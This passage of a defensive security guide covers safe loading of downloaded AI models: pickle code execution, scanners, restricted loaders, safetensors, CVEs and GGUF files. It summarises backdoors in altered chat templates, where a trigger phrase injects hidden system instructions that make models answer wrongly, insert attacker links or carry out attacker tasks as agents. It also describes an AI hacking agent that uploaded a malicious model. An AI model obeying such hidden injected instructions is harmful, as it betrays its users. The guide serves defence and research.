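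Calibration was another obstacle. Many publishers run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most, and save the result in a file called an importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, slight differences in the numbers changed 141 of the 335 groups of weights in the converted model. Publishers therefore have to release the matrix itself and include its hash in what they sign.

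Changing one compiler setting solves part of the problem. It made the output identical on both platforms that Liu and Tsai tested, for all four conversion types in their main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality, but llama.cpp had not made it the default by September 2026. A match is strong evidence that the converter did not alter the weights. Until more publishers record their settings, a mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because honest conversions also differ. Comparing the weights does not check the chat template, because a GGUF file stores it in the metadata.

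For most researchers, it is still easier to convert the original weights themselves, ideally after verifying the developer's signature. Neither approach helps if the original weights are malicious. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them, so even a correct conversion will produce the harmful model.

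## Loading weights without running hidden code

A valid signature shows that a file is the one its publisher approved, but the publisher may have put code in it. Whether that code runs depends mainly on the file's format and the program that reads it. The safetensors format is the best choice when a model is available in it, because it cannot store operations. Many older models and some new ones still use pickle files. For these, researchers can use a model scanner, which inspects a file without loading it, and a restricted loader, which permits only a fixed list of operations while reading the file.

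### Why reading a pickle file runs a program

Pickle can save almost any Python object, including a whole neural network, as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. To read the file, Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps the pieces it has made on a stack. In an example from Hugging Face, saving the harmless text "data I want to share with a friend" produces a file with five instructions.

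| Instruction | What Python does |
|---|---|
| `PROTO` | Notes which version of pickle the file uses |
| `FRAME` | Notes how many bytes follow |
| `SHORT_BINUNICODE` | Puts the text on the stack |
| `MEMOIZE` | Remembers the text in case a later instruction refers to it |
| `STOP` | Ends the program and returns whatever is on top of the stack |

Anyone can print such a list with `pickletools`, a standard Python module that reads the instructions without carrying them out.

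These five instructions are harmless, but loading a model requires more powerful ones. A model's weights are tensors, which are PyTorch's arrays of numbers. Pickle has no instruction that makes tensors, so the file names a PyTorch function that does. One instruction imports the function, others put its inputs on the stack, and the `REDUCE` instruction calls it.

The danger is that the file's author chooses which function to call. The author can only name functions already on the user's machine, but Python comes with functions that run any text as code. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a second file, to which it added instructions to print a message. Python printed the message and then returned the original data as usual. A malicious model can do the same, so the victim may get a working model and see no error.

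### How common pickle still is

Two figures on the use of pickle describe different groups of models, so the drop between them does not show a trend. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. They counted all 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, whatever their age. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Old models can stay popular for a long time, so the first figure could remain high even if nobody published another pickle file.

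The two teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, such as `.bin` and `.pt`. Qin and colleagues started with extensions too, but then checked the files for which Hugging Face had no scan result. Of those 1,266 files, 580 did not need pickle.

A researcher reproducing a paper from 2022 is therefore much more likely to need a pickle file than one trying this month's releases. But new pickle files also come from well-known developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular one in the newer sample had 7.2 million downloads a month. Some repositories contain both formats. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 and Qwen3 that came with a pickle file that records the training settings and isn't needed to run the model.

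### What a scanner's warning is worth

Hugging Face scans every pickle file that users upload. Its website lists each file's imported functions next to the file and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face says the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions as best it can.

Hugging Face's scans often produce warnings. Qin and colleagues found results for 8,859 pickle files, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. These files used `getattr`, an ordinary Python function that looks up a named part of an object, to rebuild the network. The scanner flags `getattr` because attackers can use it too.

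Most scanners have this problem because they classify a file by the names of the functions it imports. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, so it can miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list. Fickling has a list of permitted functions, but the list is so short that almost every real model imports something that isn't on it. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches.

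Qin and colleagues built DITTO to examine how a file uses each function. It works in three steps.

1. DITTO lets the normal loading library open the file and find the pickle data inside. It takes over before the library carries out any of the instructions.
2. It works through the instructions itself. Where the file would import or call a function that isn't on a list of safe ones, DITTO records the step and puts a placeholder on the stack.
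3. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they look like the rebuilding of a neural network or like something else.

The team tested DITTO and three older scanners on PickleBench, a collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
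| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The percentages exclude files that a scanner couldn't process. PickleScan's 0% therefore means that it missed none of the malicious files it scanned, but it failed to scan some of the 92. A researcher should treat a failed scan as a warning, since the file may still load normally.

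Before building PickleBench, the team had tested the older scanners on a smaller collection with 706 benign files. Of these, Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 and had wrongly labelled the other 21 unsafe. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 706, or 25.1% (25.4% of the 697 it could scan). Neither collection is a random sample of the hub, so the false-alarm rate for a typical download could be higher or lower.

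A false-alarm rate of 25.1% may sound tolerable, but it makes a warning almost meaningless when malicious files are rare. Suppose that 1 pickle file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches every malicious file. Among 10,000 files there will be one true alarm. The other 9,999 files are benign, and they produce this many false alarms:

- at a rate of 25.1%, 9,999 × 0.251 ≈ 2,510;
- at a rate of 0.7%, 9,999 × 0.007 ≈ 70.

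About 1 in 2,500 files flagged by the first scanner is malicious, compared with about 1 in 71 for the second. At ten minutes per flagged file, finding the one malicious model by manual review could take more than 400 hours with the first scanner and about 12 with the second. The true share of malicious files may be even lower. Düzgün found only five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories, though all five were GGUF files, so that count is weak evidence about pickle files.

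DITTO's results are impressive, but 92 malicious files are too few to show that it never misses one. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, a scanner that misses 1% of malicious files would have about a 40% chance of catching all 92. The choice of language model also matters. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and when the team replaced it with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92. The missed files were obvious demonstrations containing a harmless command, but that command would still have run. DITTO made no mistakes with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

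In seven of the 20 false alarms from the three runs with DeepSeek, the language model explained that the file was harmless and then labelled it malicious. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is only slight evidence that it would resist a determined attempt. By default, DITTO sends part of each file's instructions to an outside company, so it may be unsuitable for confidential models.

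Researchers have repeatedly made malicious files that scanners missed, so a clean scan isn't enough reason to load a pickle file without other protection. Scans are most useful for choosing which files to reject or examine first.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader carries out a pickle file's instructions but stops with an error if they refer to a function that isn't on its list of allowed functions. It can therefore block a dangerous function that nobody has heard of, whereas a scanner has to recognise the attack. It also blocks harmless models that need unusual functions.

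PyTorch includes a restricted weights-only loader, which allows little more than tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few standard Python containers. Users can turn it on with `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)`, and it has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6.

To see how often the loader blocks models, Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader doesn't permit. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. The blocked functions often came from reputable libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

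When the loader refuses a file, the cause is therefore probably harmless. PyTorch lets users add functions to the list, but they must decide for themselves which are safe. A class that only holds a model's settings is usually a reasonable addition. A general-purpose function such as `getattr` is riskier, because an attacker can do much more with it. Setting `weights_only=False` also stops the error, but it removes the protection completely.

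Some libraries turn off the protection without asking the user. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. One of these models, which finds the names of people and places in English text, has had more than a million downloads. Its users may load the file without restrictions even if they have a recent version of PyTorch. Before loading a pickle file through a specialised library, a researcher can search the library's source code for `weights_only=False`.

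PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues developed, analyses each library's source code to list the functions that a genuine model of that type could need, and permits only those. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load when the forbidden item is just unused metadata left over from training.

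The team tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) and blocked all the malicious ones. Each model it loaded gave the same output as with the ordinary loader. PyTorch's weights-only loader also blocked all the malicious models, but it loaded only 157 of the benign ones (62.3%).

The improvement depends heavily on the library. The 95 benign models that PyTorch's loader rejected all came from four libraries, and the loader couldn't load any models from them. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 Flair models and 10 of the 14 from PyAnnote, a speech-processing library. It loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, partly because their files used inconsistent names for the same functions.

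PickleBall typically took 14 seconds to make a list and slowed loading by about 2%, but the team had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis would work, which makes it harder for other researchers to use. The malicious models were also a limited test, because most came from Hugging Face and none was designed to defeat PickleBall. In 2025 Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combined permitted functions in a harmful way, but they left open whether one was possible.

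### When the restricted loader has a flaw

A restricted loader protects users only if its own code is correct, and PyTorch's was flawed twice in two years. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, a malicious file could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0. Ji'an Zhou, who found the bug, pointed out in a report reprinted in Kodem's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe. Users who followed the official advice were therefore also at risk.

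Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published on January 27, explains that the loader did not check some instructions and sizes properly, so a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made three days after publication. It lists no known exploitation but rates the possible technical impact as "total".

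PyTorch installed from an operating system's package repository may not include the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian Linux releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. The trixie package, version 2.6.0, has the weights-only loader on by default but predates the second fix. A single computer often has several copies of PyTorch, so it is worth running `python -c "import torch; print(torch.__version__)"` in each project to see which version it uses.

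Libraries built on PyTorch can have their own security flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes one in PyTorch Image Models, a collection of image-recognition networks. The library did not properly validate the checkpoints it read, so opening a malicious one could run code. A researcher reported the flaw on February 5, and the public advisory appeared on July 30. Version 1.0.26 of the library contains the fix, which a user who updated only PyTorch would not have received.

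The weights-only loader is still useful despite these flaws. An attacker who relies on one needs a victim with outdated software, whereas anyone who loads a pickle file without restrictions is exposed to every attack of this type. But the flaws are a good reason to use the loader inside an isolated environment, especially as updating can't protect users from a flaw that developers haven't yet fixed.

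### How safetensors works

A safetensors file contains no instructions and no names of functions to call. It has three parts: a number giving the length of the header, the header itself, and the weights. The header is a piece of JSON text that works like a table of contents. For a model with two arrays of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "weight1": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1024, 1024],
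              "data_offsets": [0, 4194304]},
  "weight2": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1024, 1024],
              "data_offsets": [4194304, 8388608]}
}
```

`F32` means each number takes four bytes, and the offsets show where each array begins and ends in the third part of the file. To load `weight2`, a program copies the bytes between its two offsets into memory and treats them as a 1,024 by 1,024 array.

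The official library makes several checks before it accepts a file.

1. The header must not exceed a maximum length.
2. The header must not use the same name twice.
3. Each array must begin exactly where the previous one ends.
4. The size calculated from the shape must match the offsets. In the example, 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 = 4,194,304 bytes.
5. The last array must end exactly where the file ends.

A file that fails a check produces an error. The checks do not examine whether the weights are the right ones, and the library even accepts infinite and "not a number" (NaN) values. A safetensors file can therefore contain a model with a hidden trigger. Using safetensors also does not make the other files in the repository safe. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a library for image generators that let a malicious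 repository run code when loaded.

### What the 2023 audit found

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit before making safetensors their default format. Two consultants from Trail of Bits, a security company, examined the library for a week in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings. None was rated high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational, and one of undetermined severity.

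The most notable finding was that the library did not make the fifth check in the list above, so it would accept a safetensors file with extra data added to the end. Such a file could also be valid in a second format. One program could load a safetensors model from it, while another loaded a different model in the Keras format. Comparing hashes would not reveal the problem, because both programs would be reading the same file. To demonstrate this, Trail of Bits published its report as a PDF that was also a ZIP archive containing four such files.

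Hugging Face changed the library to reject extra data at the end of a file. This proved a useful precaution, since the trojan Düzgün found in GGUF files in November 2026 was hidden in the equivalent place.

The other two medium-severity findings were that very large sizes could cause an error in the fourth check and that the library's developers had written too few tests with malicious files. A malicious file could make the library crash when a program tried to use the weights. A low-severity finding concerned repeated names in the header. The official library rejected them, but some other programs that read safetensors files kept only the first or last entry with a repeated name, so two programs could load different weights from the same file.

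By April 26, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The tenth was that the library accepts empty arrays. Hugging Face tried to forbid these but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasises that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but acknowledges that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. The format's simplicity is probably a better reason for confidence than a one-week audit, because much less can go wrong when a program copies numbers than when it follows a stranger's instructions. The official library is also written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and the auditors found no code in its core that bypassed this protection. The audit did not cover other programs'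 own code for reading safetensors files.

On April 8, 2026, safetensors became a PyTorch Foundation project after Hugging Face, which developed and maintained the format, contributed it (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, 2026). This puts the format under an organization separate from Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. The move didn't change how programs read the files, so researchers don't need to do anything differently.

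### Converting a pickle file to safetensors

Many repositories offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats. Transformers normally loads the safetensors version, and a user can request it explicitly by passing `use_safetensors=True` to `from_pretrained`. If the developer has published only a pickle file, a researcher can convert it to safetensors.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors is itself dangerous because the program has to read the pickle file first, which can run any code inside it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the conversion script supplied with safetensors used PyTorch's unrestricted loader. The script's documentation correctly said that nobody could put code in the new file, but did not warn that malicious code in the old one could run during conversion. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and asking users to confirm that they wanted to continue.

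A safer conversion has five steps.

1. Set up an isolated environment that has no network access and contains no passwords, access tokens or private data.
2. Copy the pickle file into it.
3. Load the file there with an up-to-date version of PyTorch and `weights_only=True`.
4. Save the tensors as a safetensors file, and copy only that file out.
5. Record the hashes of both files, then delete the environment.

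Converting a checkpoint to safetensors with the weights-only loader works well if the checkpoint contains only tensors. Some pickle files, including those of many YOLO models, contain a complete Python object, and the weights-only loader probably won't load them. The researcher can then use the unrestricted loader inside the isolated environment, but malicious code in the file could alter the weights before the script saves them. The safetensors library would still check the layout of the new file, so opening it on another machine would be fairly safe, but the model might not behave like the original. With either loader, the safetensors file holds only the arrays, so the researcher still needs trustworthy code for the network.

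Conversion is particularly useful for reproducing old experiments. The code for a paper from 2022 may work only with a version of PyTorch that lacks a restricted loader or has one with known flaws. A researcher can often convert the checkpoint to safetensors with a current version of PyTorch, then use the converted file with the old code. This may require changing the line that loads the weights.

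### Keras, ONNX and NeMo files

Some other formats can also contain pickle data. A `.nemo` file, used by Nvidia's NeMo toolkit for speech and language models, is an archive with a pickle-based checkpoint inside. It needs the same precautions as any other pickle file, even though its extension doesn't suggest this. NumPy's `.npy` and `.npz` files usually contain plain arrays but can include pickled objects, which NumPy won't load unless the user sets `allow_pickle=True`.

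Keras no longer loads NumPy arrays that contain pickle data, but the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras didn't depend on pickle. Loading a Keras model from a stranger therefore still calls for an updated library and an isolated environment. The same precautions apply to older Keras models in HDF5 files, a general format for scientific data, because Kellas and colleagues list HDF5 among the formats that can cause a program to run code when it loads them.

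ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, describes a network as a series of mathematical operations and doesn't use pickle. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse some operations in ONNX and in TensorFlow's SavedModel format in particular settings, but in 2025 they knew of no real attacks that did so. ONNX is safer than pickle, but safetensors is simpler still because it stores only the weights, not the operations to perform with them.

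## Checking configuration files, custom code, chat templates and GGUF files

Safetensors keeps hidden code out of the weights, but the other files in the repository can still be dangerous. GGUF puts most of the contents of those other files inside the model file, where they are easier to overlook.

| Material | What to read | What to replace or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Entries that name a Python file or another repository | Refuse the model if such an entry has no clear purpose |
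| Python files | All the files that the library would import | Use the library's own version of the network if it has one |
| Tokenizer files | Entries that name Python code | Take the files from the original developer's repository |
| Chat template | The whole text, compared with the original developer's | Supply a reviewed copy |
| Setup scripts and commands on the model card | Every line | Refuse a script that claims to do what an ordinary loading call already does |
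| GGUF file | The metadata, and the file's size | Convert the original weights at home, or rebuild the file |

### When to permit custom code

Transformers disables `trust_remote_code` by default. If a model needs custom Python code and the user hasn't permitted it, loading stops with an error that explains how to turn the setting on. Once on, the setting places no limit on what the imported code can do.

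Some models that seem to need custom code no longer do. Developers often publish a new kind of network as Python files first and add it to Transformers later, but the old files stay in the model's repository. It is worth trying to load the model in a current version of Transformers with custom code disabled. If it still won't load, the researcher has to review the code.

1. Download the files at a pinned revision without loading the model.
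2. Follow the entries in the configuration to every Python file that the library would import, including any in other repositories.
3. Read those files. Code for a neural network defines layers and does arithmetic on arrays. It has little reason to open network connections, start other programs, read environment variables or decode long strings of unreadable text.
4. Load the model from the reviewed local copy, inside an isolated environment.

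Reading the code works well against careless attackers, such as those behind the credential-stealing campaign of November 24, 2026, who used three Python files with "evil" in their names. Reading is less reliable when a model comes with thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, so isolation (step 4) is still needed.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the fake Llama model in that campaign. This copy of ARTEX, a hacking tool, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The tool's author withdrew it on October 8, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remain in use. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

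According to ThreatRoundup, the repository had three ways to run its code. The configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template was written to break out of the template engine. Current software with default settings protected users from all three. Transformers doesn't import the Python files unless `trust_remote_code` is on, PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks the pickle files, and Transformers renders templates in a restricted engine. Some inference servers, which run models for other programs, use an ordinary template engine and would not have blocked the template.

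The code collected Kubernetes login tokens and environment variables, which often contain access keys, and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that permitted connections only to Hugging Face would have allowed the upload. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting machines that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

The agent's own test triggered the code 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe a program that loads tokenizers. It later published a model without weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to inspect. That model seems to have targeted one model-serving platform.

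### Code that ran with the setting off

For about six months, turning off `trust_remote_code`, which many security policies rely on, was not enough to stop Transformers from running untrusted code. Pluto Security found that one added entry in `config.json` could make an ordinary `from_pretrained` call run a stranger's code without a warning. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package.

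A kernel here is a routine that quickly performs one step of a network's calculation on a graphics card. Hugging Face lets people publish kernels on its hub as Python packages. Three design decisions combined to cause the flaw.

1. Transformers copied every entry in the configuration file into its own settings, including settings meant only for internal use.
2. One internal setting chose the routine for attention, the step in which a model relates the words in a text to each other. That setting could refer to a package on the hub.
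3. The library downloaded the package and imported it without asking the user.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, ten days after Pluto Security reported it. A configuration file can no longer change the internal setting, and kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection now need `trust_remote_code` as well. But the release notes mentioned the fix only in one line among routine kernel changes. The CVE entry appeared on May 24, 81 days after the release, so researchers who relied on published CVE numbers had no warning until then.

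Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week. This figure overstates how many machines were at risk, because it includes downloads by people who didn't have `kernels` installed. Between August 2025 and March 2026, PyPI recorded about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on servers with graphics cards, which often hold valuable credentials and data.

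Researchers who reproduce published results need to be especially careful. Three of the six most-downloaded Transformers versions of all time are vulnerable 4.57 releases, so a recent paper's instructions may well require one of them. The command `python -c "import transformers; print(transformers.__version__)"` shows which version a project uses. If an experiment needs the old version, removing `kernels` closes this particular route. Users can also check models they have already downloaded for the configuration entry named in Pluto Security's post.

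Pluto Security criticises the fix for blocking two named settings instead of accepting only settings known to be safe. Another internal setting might later turn out to be dangerous. CVE-2026-5241 is a second case of code running with `trust_remote_code` off, so researchers should install the current release instead of stopping at 5.3.0. They should still leave `trust_remote_code` off because that blocks the simplest attacks, but they should also load models from strangers in an environment with no credentials.

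### How a chat template adds text the user never sees

A chat template combines the messages in a conversation into the single continuous text that a language model reads. If a user types "Summarise this abstract", the template might produce a marker that opens the system instructions, a sentence telling the model to be helpful, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's words, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The model continues the text from there. Most chat programs show the user only the typed message and the reply.

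Someone who edits a chat template can add a sentence to the system instructions, which models learn to treat as authoritative. Templates can also contain conditions. An altered template can add the sentence only when the user's message contains a certain phrase and otherwise produce the same text as the original, so ordinary use and casual testing would not reveal the change.

An attack on the template engine itself is a separate risk. In 2024 a security researcher showed that a template could run Python code in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, because the interface used an unrestricted engine (CVE-2024-34359). Version 0.2.72 fixed this. Düzgün notes that programs written in C++ use a restricted engine with no Python behind it. But these restrictions don't stop a template from adding text, because templates are designed to do that.

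Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well such instructions work. They altered the templates, but not the weights, of 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model with its original and altered templates, each with and without a trigger phrase in the user's message.

| Outcome, averaged over models | Original template, no trigger phrase | Altered template with trigger phrase |
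|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Reply contains the attacker's link, visibly | 0% | 90% |
| Reply contains the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Reply contains the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

Using the trigger phrase without the altered template, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average and never produced the link. The wrong answers were hard to notice. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model confidently answered a medical doctor, but the correct answer was a priest. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on models that classify text, so researchers who use a local model to label data face a similar risk.

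Switching to another program doesn't protect against an altered chat template. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four common programs for running models. On average, success rates stayed within 5% of those with llama.cpp. All four programs build the prompt from the same altered template before the model runs.

The team also tested three models as agents in simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. With the trigger phrase present, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's task in 69% of cases, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the phrase, the rate was never above 0.8%. When Qwen3-8B didn't carry out the attacker's task, it had usually considered only the user's task or run out of space while reasoning, rather than refused. When the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded, its written reasoning always mentioned the hidden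 instruction, so users may sometimes catch such instructions by reading a model's reasoning.

Defences designed for malicious instructions in emails and web pages did little against malicious chat templates, because a template's instructions appear among the system instructions. In a separate test, where the attacker tried to make the agent choose a particular tool, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also made the agent fail every legitimate task.

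Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face. The site's security scans didn't flag them because the templates contained only ordinary template logic. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running local models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper was written. They removed the models afterwards. The results are strong evidence that altered templates work, but they don't show how often attackers use them.

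### What a GGUF file contains

A GGUF file has five parts, in this order.

1. A header.
2. A table of metadata, which holds the settings, the tokenizer and the chat template.
3. A table that gives the name, size and position of each array of weights.
4. Padding, so that the weights begin at a convenient position.
5. The weights.

Runtimes such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its tables point to. If someone adds a program after the last array, the model loads and behaves as usual, and the runtime gives no warning.

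Researchers can use the tables to check the file for extra data. If the weights start at byte 6,000,000 and the last array ends 4,000,000,000 bytes after that, the file should be 4,006,000,000 bytes long, apart from perhaps a few bytes of padding. If it is 11 million bytes longer, it contains something besides the model.

A GGUF file can also be used to attack the program that loads it. One such program, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++, languages in which a program can accidentally write past the end of the memory it has reserved. It uses counts and sizes from the file to calculate how much memory it needs. A malicious file can contain values so large that the calculation overflows and gives a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and writes data over whatever is next to it. Often this just crashes the program, but an attacker may be able to use it to run code.

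CVE-2026-27940 is an overflow of this kind in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. The developers had fixed a similar one, CVE-2025-53630, in 2025, but missed some of the calculations. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker only needs the victim to open the file, so a file with a clean chat template can still be dangerous.

The remedy is an update, and a researcher may need to update several programs. Sun (2026), in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*, writes that llama.cpp's engine also powers the local-model programs Ollama, LM Studio and Jan. Each may include an older copy of the engine until its developers release an update. Transformers has also been able to run GGUF models efficiently since September 2026, so people who have never installed llama.cpp may now be opening these files.

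### The scan of November 26, 2026

Altered templates had only been demonstrated in the laboratory when Düzgün searched Hugging Face for real ones. The scan, published by the Malspark project, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, totaling 2.56 petabytes of weights.

Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports that Düzgün handled the large amount of data by requesting only the header and the end of each GGUF file. The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them. Düzgün then manually reviewed the suspicious repositories and excluded security tests and research samples, which left five malicious models from two accounts.

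An account called Mir2k published two of these models, which had 1,946 downloads by November 27. The account opened on November 22 and immediately created 12 more repositories, all empty and named after expected models such as Qwen4-27B. Its operator may have planned to fill them when the real models came out. On November 26, the account replaced the clean templates of both published models twice, about nine hours apart, to add the command that starts the hidden Windows trojan.

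The trojan couldn't start unless the user ran the command. Once running, it could steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets.

The other account, timdedid, targeted people who run agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with 482 downloads. The template added a false instruction to download and run a script, but only if the user's message contained a common phrase. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

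Total downloads across the two campaigns rose from 1,502 on the day of the scan to 2,428, and nearly all of the increase came from Mir2k's models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives a later count of 2,807. As Cornelißen points out, the number of infected computers is unknown. It could be very small.

The scan can't show that the remaining models are clean, although finding only five in more than three million is reassuring. It didn't read most of the weights, so it could not have found altered behaviour there. In laboratory tests, Düzgün also hid data in other parts of a GGUF file, including parts of the weights that don't affect the model's output. An attacker who knows which patterns scanners look for can write template logic that avoids them. The scan also covered only one hub on one day, and Mir2k's account didn't exist a week earlier.

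The count of five also includes only models that looked like real attacks. Düzgün excluded security tests and research samples, which may still contain working attacks, so the low count doesn't mean that every other template is safe to use.

Hugging Face's virus scan doesn't fill these gaps. Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the scan checks only files smaller than 2 GB, and many GGUF models are larger. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

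### Replacing the template and rebuilding the file

Template tampering is easier to find than altered weights, because a template is readable text and usually has an original to compare it with. In April 2026, Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 different templates, according to Fogel and colleagues. Checking a template takes four steps.

1. Find the template in the original developer's repository, usually in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`.
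2. Extract the entry `tokenizer.chat_template` from the GGUF file with a tool that reads metadata without running the model.
3. Compare the two line by line. Look closely at any added condition that depends on the user's words and at any added instruction in ordinary language.
4. Save the reviewed template as a separate file and use that one.

Comparing the template with the original is much more reliable than reading it alone. The alterations in the experiments took fewer than ten lines, while a genuine template can run to hundreds. A difference doesn't prove tampering, since people also change templates for good reasons, such as adding their organisation's instructions. Fogel and colleagues think the comparison would cause too many false alarms for organisations that customise many templates. A researcher with one model to check can read the lines that differ, and use the original if the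 purpose of those lines isn't clear.

In llama.cpp, the option `--chat-template-file` replaces the template in the model file. Ollama users can set `TEMPLATE` in a Modelfile, Ollama's settings file for a model. Transformers accepts a template through the `chat_template` argument of `apply_chat_template`. The replacement has to suit the model, because the wrong markers make the answers worse. It applies only where the user has set it, so if a colleague opens the same GGUF file in another program, that program will probably use the template in the file.

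Supplying a new template also leaves any hidden program on the disk. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks a GGUF file's template and structure without running the model. It can also write a copy without the hidden data, keeping the weights unchanged. It can examine a model on Hugging Face before the user downloads it, by requesting only the parts it needs.

The tool was published only on November 27, 2026. Cornelißen hadn't tested it and advises reading its code first and running it in isolation. A rebuilt file has a different hash, so it no longer matches the original's published hash or signature. The researcher should verify the original before rebuilding it and record the hashes of both files. Rebuilding doesn't change the weights, so any behaviour that someone trained into them remains.

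## Isolating the machine that runs the model

Isolation means running software where it can reach only chosen files, devices and networks. Scanners, signatures and code reviews are meant to stop a harmful file before it runs, but each sometimes fails. Isolation limits the damage when that happens, and it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

Researchers can choose from the five levels of separation in the table. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and decides what each program may do. The host is the computer that runs a container or virtual machine. The last column is a rule of thumb, not an official standard.

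| Level | What malicious code can still reach | Cost | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
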